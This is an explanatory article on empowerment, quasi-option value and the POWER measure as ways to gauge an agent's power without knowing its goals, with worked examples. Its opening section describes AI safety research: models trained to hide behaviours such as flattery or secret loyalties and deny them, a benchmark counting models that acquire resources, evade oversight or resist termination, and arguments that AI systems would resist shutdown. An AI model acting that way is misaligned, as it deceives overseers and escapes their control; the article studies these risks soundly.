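# Empowerment and attainable utility as measures of an agent's power

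## Why measure power without knowing an agent's goals

Empowerment, option value and attainable utility are numerical measures of how much control an agent has over what happens around it. An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, or a program that manages a server on its own. The measures differ a lot mathematically, but none requires knowing what the agent wants. That is why people who worry about AI systems escaping human control have taken an interest in them.

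The interest in such measures comes from the difficulty of knowing an AI system's goals. Developers choose the reward they give a system in training, but they do not directly choose what it learns to pursue, which may differ. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys. It also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and in places full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. That error was easy to see, but a similar one would be much harder to see in a system with a wide range of behaviour, and hardest in one that had a reason to hide it.

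In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor can find hidden behaviours in a language model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained each version not to admit to it. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator, questioning a version at length and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best added tool, which used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activations did worse than the best prompting tools, and one that steered the target toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. A stronger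 investigator would presumably do better, though a stronger target might also hide its behaviour better. The experimenters could also check the guesses because they had planted a single known behaviour in each version, whereas an auditor of a real system doesn't know what is hidden or how many things there are to find.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that people making safety decisions should assume nobody can inspect or list all the goals a system has learned through current training techniques. The paper calls this a simplification that is true enough to reason with, and asks for more theoretical work before anyone relies on it for future systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further, citing a result that finite observations cannot in general certify alignment properties over an unlimited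 range of inputs. If so, testing could not guarantee alignment, though it could still provide evidence. Thorstad grants that some misaligned goals may escape detection but doubts that they would be bad enough to threaten humanity, partly because current language models show a good grasp of what people mean by their instructions. He may be right, but his argument doesn't give anyone a way to read the goals.

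A warning sign that worked without knowledge of an agent's goals would avoid the difficulty. Institutions already rely on such signs with people. For example, a bank can limit how much a clerk may transfer alone without knowing what the clerk wants.

The reason to expect such a sign in AI systems is the idea that power helps with most goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and that these tendencies would be "present unless explicitly counteracted". The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist shutdown and try to break into other machines. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the general thesis that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, better technology and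 more resources, raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An observer could then predict something about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. Bostrom added that the effort may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot acquire resources easily or that faces rivals of similar strength, and that even where the thesis holds, it does not let anyone foresee the agent's particular actions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of the aims on such lists are forms of power, and several researchers have since proved mathematical versions of the claim.

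The usefulness of such a measure depends on whether anyone can apply it in a real deployment, where nobody can list all the situations the agent might get into. It also depends on whether a higher measurement means that the agent has become more dangerous or merely that it has received a better tool.

### Holding, seeking and using power

An agent holds power when it can bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether or not it does. It seeks power when it acts to gain more, and it uses power when it brings about an outcome that its position allows. Suppose a company gives a software agent the administrator's password to its servers so that the agent can install updates. The agent now holds a great deal of power over the company, but it has not sought any, and if it only installs the updates, it will have used very little.

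Empowerment and the other measures concern how much power an agent has. Tarsney describes power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, deliberately leaving out the agent's wishes. A concept meant for predicting agents whose goals nobody knows cannot depend on those goals, so it cannot define power as the ability to get what one wants, as people sometimes do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) likewise takes power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and says that an action seeks power if it leads to states in which the agent has more of it. This definition ignores motive, so an agent that stumbled into a powerful position would count as seeking power.

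Tests of inclination measure how readily an agent seeks power, not how much it has. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark from Propensity Labs, has language models work as system administrators in a realistic Linux environment and measures how often they acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. After a correction based on human judgments, the estimated rates ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. The test detected power-seeking every time the prompts explicitly called for it, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive test. However, they cover only one kind of job, and every model, as an administrator, had considerable power over its machine whatever its score.

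Researchers disagree about whether an agent will seek power just because power would be useful to it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends modelling systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) as having power-seeking among their goals, arguing that such training rewards success and so teaches whatever helps achieve it. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He considers the claim that an agent will pursue power stronger than the claim that power would help it, and the claim that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity far stronger still. Measuring an agent's power does not settle this dispute,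 because a high figure indicates only what the agent could do, and predicting what it will do takes further evidence.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the measures start from the same simplified model of an agent's situation, the Markov decision process, which has four parts. States are the ways the world can be, such as the positions on a chessboard. Actions are what the agent can do. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every combination of state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for states that are better by some standard. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the description of the state must include any history that matters.

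A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, possibly at random. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes language-model agents this way, except that the agent sees only an observation of the state, and notes that the policy depends on both the model and the prompt. The prompt can include the system's standing instructions, its memories and its own written reasoning. Two copies of one model with different instructions can therefore follow different policies.

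The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that an agent following the policy can expect from there on. Since a process may run forever, the total needs a limit of some kind. One can set a horizon and count only a fixed number of steps. Or one can use a discount factor, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards:

value = expected total of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

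where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Take an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step without end. With γ = 0.9 the value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0.5 it is only 2, and with a horizon of five steps and no discounting it is 5. The choice matters for any measure of power, because a plan that pays off late, such as building a factory, looks nearly worthless to a measure that looks only a few steps ahead. An optimal policy for a reward function is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

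In this language a goal is a reward function, and a measure of power might not need the agent's own, because states, actions and transition probabilities determine what the agent can bring about. Turner and colleagues start from those three alone, which they call a rewardless Markov decision process. Some measures never add a reward function, while others add many as yardsticks, chosen by whoever is measuring, and the agent need not care about any of them.

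### Information in bits

Empowerment comes from information theory, whose unit is the bit. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a quantity before one learns it. If the quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

with the sum running over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because one can nearly always guess the result.

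Mutual information is how much, on average, learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin out of sight and Ben calls out the result. If Ben is always right, his call carries 1 bit about the coin, and if he calls at random it carries none. If he gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever side came up, his listeners still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the call has given them about 0.53.

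If Ann switches to a coin with heads on both sides, Ben calls it correctly every time, but his call carries 0 bits because the result was already certain. Mutual information depends on both how much the source varies and how accurately the message reflects it. For an agent, the source is its choice of action and the message is the later state of the world, so an agent that always does the same thing scores zero, no matter how much it could have done.

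### The three-machine example

The measures can be compared in a case small enough to work out by hand. An agent gives a machine one of four commands, and the machine settles permanently into one of four outcomes, A, B, C or D. There are three versions of the machine.

| Command | Two-sure machine | Four-sure machine | Four-noisy machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A with probability 0.7; B, C, D with 0.1 each |
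| 2 | A | B | B with probability 0.7; A, C, D with 0.1 each |
| 3 | B | C | C with probability 0.7; A, B, D with 0.1 each |
| 4 | B | D | D with probability 0.7; A, B, C with 0.1 each |

Each machine can be modeled as a decision process with a starting state and four outcome states. Only the first action can affect the outcome, because every later action leaves the agent where it is. The example has no reward function, so one must be added to use a measure that needs it.

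The four-sure machine should score highest. An agent using it can do everything it could do at the two-sure machine, and can also reach C and D. It can even imitate the four-noisy machine by rolling a ten-sided die and departing from its intended command on three of the ten faces. An agent at either of the other machines cannot imitate the four-sure machine.

The two-sure machine and the four-noisy machine are much harder to rank. The first gives the agent complete control over two outcomes, while the second gives it unreliable control over four, and the everyday notion of power does not settle which is more. Tarsney argues that this problem is general, and that some options cannot be ranked by power without substantive information about an agent's final goals.

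The variety of outcomes does not distinguish the two machines. If the agent gives commands at random, each equally often, then each outcome comes up a quarter of the time on the four-sure machine. The same is true on the four-noisy machine, since 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25. The outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits in both cases, so telling the machines apart requires a record of the commands as well as the outcomes.

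## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can determine

Mutual information uses the record of commands as well as the outcomes, so it can tell the four-sure machine from the four-noisy one. But it also depends on how often the agent gives each command. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, removed that dependence. They supposed that the agent could choose its actions with any probabilities at all, and took the probabilities that made the mutual information largest:

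empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here t is the present time step and n is the horizon. Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting now, and aⁿ is one particular sequence, such as "left, left, up", which the agent picks with probability p(aⁿ). Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's sensor reading after the last action has taken effect. The maximum is over every way of dividing probability among the sequences. The probability of each sensor reading after each sequence, p(sₜ₊ₙ | aⁿ), stays fixed during this maximization. It depends on the world, the agent's body and where the agent starts.

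Information theorists call such a fixed set of probabilities a channel, and the maximum is its channel capacity. A telephone line is a channel between two people, but in empowerment the agent is at both ends, since its actions go in and its sensors pick up what comes out. The agent doesn't have to behave at random. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent's controller removed and studying the body that remains.

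### The three machines in bits

On the two-sure machine each command has a certain result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. With two outcomes the entropy is at most 1 bit, which the agent reaches by making A and B equally likely. Having two commands for each outcome does not raise this maximum. On the four-sure machine the same reasoning gives 2 bits.

On the four-noisy machine every command leaves some uncertainty to subtract:

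−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.360 + 0.997 = 1.357 bits

Each of the four commands leaves 1.357 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so the command carries the most information about the outcome when the outcomes are as varied as possible. Choosing the commands with equal probability gives the outcomes their maximum entropy of 2 bits, so the empowerment is 2 − 1.357 = 0.643 bits.

| Machine | Greatest outcome entropy | Uncertainty left by the command | Empowerment | Equivalent number of sure outcomes |
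|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sure | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 2 |
| Four-sure | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 4 |
| Four-noisy | 2 bits | 1.357 bits | 0.643 bits | 1.56 |

The four unreliable options therefore count for less than the two reliable ones. If the four-noisy machine settles on A, the agent probably gave command 1, but there is a 30 percent chance it gave another. If the agent uses only commands 1 and 3 on the two-sure machine, the outcome always identifies the command. To match the two-sure machine's 1 bit, the noisy machine would have to obey about 81 percent of the time, with its errors still spread evenly.

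This ranking does not take into account which outcome an agent needs. An agent that needed outcome D would be better off at the four-noisy machine, because the two-sure machine cannot produce D. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes channel capacity as the most bits that a channel can transmit reliably, but that reliability comes from using the channel many times and building redundancy into the message. An agent that gives the four-noisy machine a single irreversible command cannot do this, so it will still fail three times in ten despite the machine's capacity of 0.643 bits.

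### Why equal probabilities are not enough

The maximisation is needed because giving every action the same probability, though simpler, can understate how much an agent's actions can determine. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If the agent uses them equally often, it almost always ends up in state 1, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (the unit that results from using natural logarithms). Yet the agent can choose between the two states with complete certainty. The maximisation gives half the probability to action 100 and the rest to the other 99 actions, so the agent's empowerment is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

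Software agents are an extreme case of this, since most strings an agent could type at a command line would only produce an error message. The problem also gets worse with longer plans. Jung and colleagues describe a three-state world in which one state is a trap the agent can never leave. From a neighbouring state the agent can always secure two distinct outcomes, and its empowerment corresponds to two outcomes at every horizon from one step to five. If all action sequences are given equal probability, that number falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because a large share of the 32 possible five-step sequences end in the trap.

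### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The best probabilities usually have no formula. Blahut and Arimoto each published an algorithm in 1972 that finds them by repeated adjustment, and Klyubin and colleagues used it from the start. Below, a stands for an action or a sequence of actions, and s stands for a sensor reading.

1. Give every action the same probability p(a).
2. Work out how likely each reading is overall: p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a), summing over the actions.
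3. Give each action a score for how far its results depart from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], summing over the readings. An action with unusual results scores high, and one whose results are commonplace scores low.
4. Average the scores, Σ p(a) d(a). This is the current estimate of empowerment.
5. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then divide all of them by their sum so that they add up to 1. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

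In the example with 100 actions, state 1 starts with an overall probability of 0.99 and state 2 with 0.01. Each of the 99 common actions scores 0.0145 bits, while action 100 scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Step 5 then divides each action's probability by the probability of its outcome. The results for the 99 common actions add up to 1, and the result for action 100 is also 1. The final division gives the common actions a combined probability of one half and action 100 the other half, so the algorithm reaches the answer in one round.

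Noise makes the algorithm slower. Suppose an agent has one command that always produces A and another that produces A or B with equal chance. Using them equally gives 0.311 bits. The algorithm lowers the probability of the unreliable command from 0.5 to 0.464, then to 0.441, and gradually towards 0.4. At 0.4, both commands have the same score, and the empowerment is 0.322 bits. On the four-noisy machine, however, the algorithm has nothing to adjust, since each command scores 0.643 from the first round.

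Empowerment becomes harder to compute as the number of possible action sequences grows. With two actions to choose from at each step, there are 1,024 ten-step sequences, but with ten actions there are ten billion. In the version that Jung and colleagues use for continuous worlds, the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. For larger problems, researchers use approximations such as variational, contrastive and Gaussian estimators.

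### Which effects count

Whether two actions have the same result depends on what you observe. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The same page is visible afterwards, but a reader who can feel which hand moved perceives two different results. They judge results by what the agent's own sensors detect. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect of this, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

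The choice of what the agent senses can double the score of the two-sure machine. An agent that senses only the final outcome has 1 bit. If each command also lights its own lamp, which stays lit, all four commands lead to different readings and the agent has 2 bits, although it has gained only the ability to see which command it gave.

Empowerment also leaves out effects that an agent cannot sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. Leaving out such effects may be sensible when explaining how an animal develops, but it is bad for safety, because a program that deleted files without ever checking on them would have no measured power over those files. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using another record of the world, such as a server's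 logs. The 2005 definition allows any quantity that the actions can influence to replace the final sensor reading, including the whole series of readings along the way. The result then depends on what the evaluator decides to record.

Empowerment also depends on how finely the agent's sensor distinguishes outcomes. A dial with 1,000 positions gives about 10 bits if the sensor distinguishes them all, and 3.3 bits if it distinguishes only ten. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, point out that empowerment is infinite in every state of a continuous world without noise, so they instead measure the logarithm of the volume of states that a robot can reach without a collision. Jung and colleagues give their agents a finite set of actions, which keeps empowerment finite, but every state still receives the maximum score because each action leads to a slightly different state. They add a little artificial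 noise to make the scores differ between states, so the scores partly reflect how much noise they chose.

Empowerment estimates also depend on what one assumes about the starting state. In an experiment with a Sony robot dog, Klyubin and colleagues had the robot tilt its head at random while a distance sensor took readings, and they sometimes put a book in front of it. The same tilt had different effects depending on whether the book was there. The estimates ran from 0.61 to 2.15 bits when the calculation took the book's presence into account and from 0.52 to 2.03 bits when it didn't, depending on how finely the experimenters divided the tilts and readings. Empowerment averaged over known starting states is never lower than the figure for an agent that cannot tell those states apart, and is usually higher.

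### How far ahead to look

Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of the measure. In their example, a predator chasing prey uses energy and time, which lowers its empowerment over a short horizon, but a successful hunt prolongs its life and raises its empowerment over a longer horizon. In an open grid where nothing else happens, empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, and it jumps when an object that the agent can move comes within range. The horizon makes no difference on the three machines, because commands after the first have no effect.

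For their robots, Daubt and Redder consider the horizon more important than the number of trajectories they simulate. With too long a horizon, every trajectory may end in a crash, and too short a horizon gives little information. They set it to the longest time the robot could need to stop. A simulated drone trained on a reward weighted by their measure completed up to 99 percent of 100 varied courses, compared with 82 percent for one trained on the ordinary reward.

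With a long enough horizon, every state can have the same empowerment. In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* notes that an agent that maximises empowerment in such a world therefore moves to wherever it can reach the most future states. Now suppose that the agent can get from any state to any other, can stand still, and senses the full state. Let N be the number of states and D the number of steps between the two that are farthest apart. Once n is at least D, the agent can reach all N states from wherever it starts, using up any spare steps by standing still, so every state has an empowerment of log₂ N.

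For example, an agent on a square grid of 25 cells can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is.

| Horizon | Cells within reach from the centre | Empowerment at the centre | Cells within reach from a corner | Empowerment in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 4 steps | 25 | 4.64 bits | 15 | 3.91 bits |
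| 8 steps | 25 | 4.64 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |

The centre has an advantage only when the horizon is too short for the agent to cross the grid. In a deterministic world, any differences in empowerment that remain at longer horizons must come from moves the agent cannot undo. In the four-sure machine, for example, the agent's command settles the machine for good, so its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.

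### Fixed plans and plans that react

In the 2005 definition, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing what happens along the way. Researchers call this an open-loop plan. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), this drastically simplifies the computation because each sequence can be treated as a single action. But most agents observe what has happened and adjust. A plan that allows for this is called closed-loop.

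The difference can be large. Suppose the four-noisy machine gave the agent a second turn, in which it could either keep the outcome or give a new command. An agent following a blind plan would gain nothing, because it would either keep the first outcome regardless or replace it with one just as unreliable. The score would stay at 0.643 bits. An agent that could see the first outcome would keep it if it was the intended one and try again if it wasn't. It would succeed with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and each of the other outcomes would have probability 0.03. The remaining uncertainty would fall to 0.579 bits, so the score would rise to 1.42 bits. The noisy machine would now rank above the two-sure machine, for which a second turn adds nothing.

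Reactive plans need a different formula as well. Imagine a lamp that comes on either red or green and keeps its colour, and an agent that always presses the button of the matching colour. The button presses carry 1 bit of information about the colour of the lamp a moment later, but they have no effect on it. A version of empowerment that Capdepuy proposed in 2011, and that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts as its starting point, avoids this mistake by replacing mutual information with directed information:

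I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summing over the steps i = 1 to n

Here Oᵢ is what the agent observes after its action Aᵢ. Each term measures how much more someone who knows all the earlier observations would learn about the latest one from the actions so far. Someone who has already seen the lamp's colour learns nothing more about it from the button, so the agent gets no credit for copying. The formula also includes intermediate observations, so its values are not directly comparable with scores that use only the final one.

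### What an agent could do and what it does

Effective empowerment is calculated from the policy the agent actually follows, without the maximisation. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls it on-policy empowerment and notes that it can never exceed the capacity. Suppose an agent at the four-sure machine gives command 1 nine times in ten and divides the remaining tenth equally among the other three commands. The machine's capacity is still 2 bits, but the agent's effective empowerment is 0.63 bits, slightly less than the capacity of the four-noisy machine.

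The calculation has to hold the starting state fixed. Belikov describes an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions vary between rooms and reveal a lot about which room it is in, but within each room it always takes the same action, so its effective empowerment is close to zero.

Low effective empowerment can mean either that an agent has little power or that it has a lot and behaves predictably. An agent that reliably took the single best action in every state would score zero, however much it achieved. The effective version has the advantage that an observer can estimate it from a record of the agent's behaviour, whereas capacity also depends on the results of actions that the agent may never have tried. In most of their 2008 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues needed a model of the world in which they could put the agent back in the same situation and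 try a different action.

### Empowerment as a motive

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment to explain how animals cope when one wrong action can be fatal and evolution gives only sparse feedback. They suggested that this single quantity might guide many species towards good situations, and did not intend it as a warning sign. Sugar increases what a bacterium can do next, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Players of the board game Othello had already found that having many available moves is an advantage. Empowerment extends that idea to noisy worlds and to cases where several moves have the same result.

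Their first experiments, in the 2005 paper, used empowerment to design bodies. An agent on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre could move one cell at a time or stay put. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points and registered which of them received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm varied the layout of the points and kept the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment. At the source, the best sensor reached 4.322 bits (log₂ 20), the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. Twenty cells away along both axes, the best result was 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven readings. Near the source the points formed a cluster that roughly located the agent, and farther out they formed an arc that gave only its direction from the source.

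The researchers then fixed a sensor with 16 readings and let the actions evolve. Near the source, four actions were enough to reach the maximum of 4 bits. Farther away, the agent could not travel far enough in four steps to change the reading much, so it reached only 2.807 bits. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, it reached 4 bits everywhere they tested.

In 2008 the same researchers applied the measure to a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged on top that falls over unless the cart is kept moving the right way. Their program had no instruction to keep the pole up. At each step it pushed the cart left or right, whichever led to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment, and this balanced the pole. Once the pole has tipped too far, no push can affect where it ends up, so empowerment is zero. A pole leaning to one side and already swinging back scored up to 0.07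 bits more than an upright one, but the cart could not reach those states by its own pushes.

Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid. It rose near a waiting passenger and, with the passenger on board, near the destination. The taxi can pick up or drop off a passenger at these places, but the program was not given this as the taxi's job. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, used empowerment to rate positions in Sokoban and Pac-Man for an artificial player that was not given the goal of the game.

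High empowerment is a good position to be in before one knows the task, even though it is the wrong aim for some tasks. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of making the pole fall to the right. They point out that someone who starts with the pole upright can easily let it fall, while someone who starts with a fallen pole may be unable to raise it. Omohundro and Bostrom expect advanced AI systems to acquire resources for much the same reason, but a system built to maximise empowerment would seek that kind of control by design.

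### When agents affect one another

When empowerment is calculated for one agent, all other agents are treated as part of its environment, so their behaviour can determine the result. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a switch, and a lamp is on when exactly one of the two switches is up. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ann controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of empowerment. If he sets his switch at random and she must choose without seeing it, the lamp is on half the time whatever she does, so she has 0 bits, even though her switch and the wiring are unchanged.

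*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method for calculating empowerment when several agents act at once. It models each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state, and everybody else's actions as interference. Each agent has a limited amount of force, and the best way to use it depends on what the others do, so the method adjusts the agents one at a time until none could raise its own empowerment by changing alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that actions are small, Gaussian-distributed random pushes and that the world responds in proportion to them.

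The first simulation joined two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each pendulum had its own agent, which could turn that pendulum's hinge and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When each agent acted to raise its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent's pendulum tended to stand upright and hold the other down. Agents of similar strength could both get their pendulums upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right-hand agent instead acted to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum stood upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have stood up alone.

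Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without further control, the flock lined up, and average empowerment fell because each agent had less and less influence over its own heading. When the agents pursued their own empowerment, they kept it much higher, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The outcome probably depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast this split with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible and formed a single, aligned flock.

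In another simulation, 99 of 100 agents acted to raise the empowerment of one designated leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock. The other agents lined up with one another and gave up their freedom of direction.

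## Option value and average attainable value

Empowerment doesn't depend on what outcomes are worth. An agent that can choose between two treasures has 1 bit of empowerment, and so does an agent that can choose between two pebbles. Economists have instead studied control by asking what having a choice is worth. Their calculations use the values of the options but don't require knowing in advance which option will be best. Turner and colleagues' measure of power has the same form as one economists worked out decades earlier.

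### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land, and introduced what economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is something to learn by waiting.

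*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest case. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the planner learns at the start of the second period what each use is worth in that period. Suppose that development yields 1 in the first period and 6 in the second. Preservation yields nothing in the first period and either 10 or 0 in the second, with equal chances.

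A planner who works only with averages will develop at once, for a total of 7. Preserved land is worth 5 on average in the second period, so waiting seems to offer at most 6, from developing then. But a planner who waits will know which use is better, and will get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average. Waiting is therefore better than developing at once. The option value is the difference between choosing after learning and choosing before:

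option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]) = 8 − 6 = 2

Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The difference is never negative, because a planner who has learned something can always ignore it. Fisher notes that the difference doesn't depend on risk aversion. An older concept called "option value" does depend on it and can be negative, which is why Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value".

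Fisher also argues that this quantity equals the value of being able to postpone an investment, which Dixit and Pindyck had compared to a financial option to buy shares. The two are equal only when the planner would wait even with no prospect of learning anything. In the land example the planner would not, so the right to postpone is worth 1, because it raises the best total from 7 to 8, while Fisher's quantity is 2. The 2 is the useful measure of an agent's control, because it compares the same set of options with and without the ability to make an informed choice among them.

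### Counting the options

The land example needs benefits and probabilities, and some economists wanted to measure freedom of choice without either. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that three modest-looking conditions leave only one way to do it:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
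3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together these conditions mean that freedom must be measured by counting the options. For example, they imply that a choice of tea or coffee offers the same freedom as a choice of milk or water. Tea alone and milk alone offer equal freedom, so adding coffee to both shows that tea or coffee offers the same freedom as milk or coffee. Coffee alone and water alone also offer equal freedom, so adding milk to both shows that milk or coffee offers the same freedom as milk or water. So tea or coffee offers the same freedom as milk or water, regardless of anyone's preferences among the drinks. The same steps work for sets of any size.

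Counting options gives full weight to bad options and near-identical ones. By this measure, a choice of tea, coffee or poison offers as much freedom as a choice of tea, coffee or soup, and three brands of bottled water offer as much as a car, a bicycle and a train. Counting also ignores reliability. The four-noisy machine would tie with the four-sure machine because both have the same number of possible outcomes.

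### Averaging over tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, had already studied a more flexible way to rank sets of options. He considered a person who first picks a set and later picks one thing from it, and who regards every set as at least as good as any part of it. Such a person may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one. Someone booking a restaurant, for instance, may prefer one that serves both steak and fish to one that serves only steak and to one that serves only fish, because she doesn't know what she will feel like eating. Kreps showed that, under a few further assumptions, such a person chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu like this:

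value of a menu = Σ p(taste) × (value of the best item on the menu, for that taste)

Suppose the diner is equally likely to want steak or fish, and a meal is worth 10 to her if it is what she wants and 4 if it isn't. A menu with only one of the two is worth 7 on average, and a menu with both is worth 10. Adding a plate of gravel leaves the value at 10, because she would never order it, and adding a second steak much like the first raises the value very little. This answers the objections to counting options, but only because the diner's assumed tastes already specify which meals she would never want and which are nearly the same to her. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) extends the formula to menus that depend on circumstances outside the person's control, so the value is an average over both circumstances and tastes.

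In a richer setting, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, found that a person's choices between menus determine an essentially unique set of tastes. They also allowed for people who sometimes want fewer options, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake. But Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that the representations then available could not separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. If the diner wanted steak only one time in three but cared twice as much on those occasions, she would still rank all the menus in the same order.

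### POWER

Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER, in capitals. To find the POWER of a state s, one draws many reward functions from a chosen probability distribution, works out how well an agent starting in s could do on each, and takes the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and γ is the discount factor. V*(s) is the attainable utility of s, the highest expected total discounted reward that any policy could achieve from s. E is now an average over reward functions.

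The other two parts of the formula make POWER values comparable. The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot change. The weights on the remaining steps are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

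POWER has the same form as Kreps's formula, with the futures that the agent could bring about as the menu and the reward functions as the tastes. The agent picks the best future for each reward function. However, Kreps infers the tastes from a person's own choices, whereas in POWER the evaluator supplies the reward functions. Sadowski's point also applies to POWER, because a reward function with large numbers counts for more in the average. An evaluator who scored one goal from 0 to 1,000 and all the others from 0 to 1 would mostly be measuring how well the agent could achieve that one goal.

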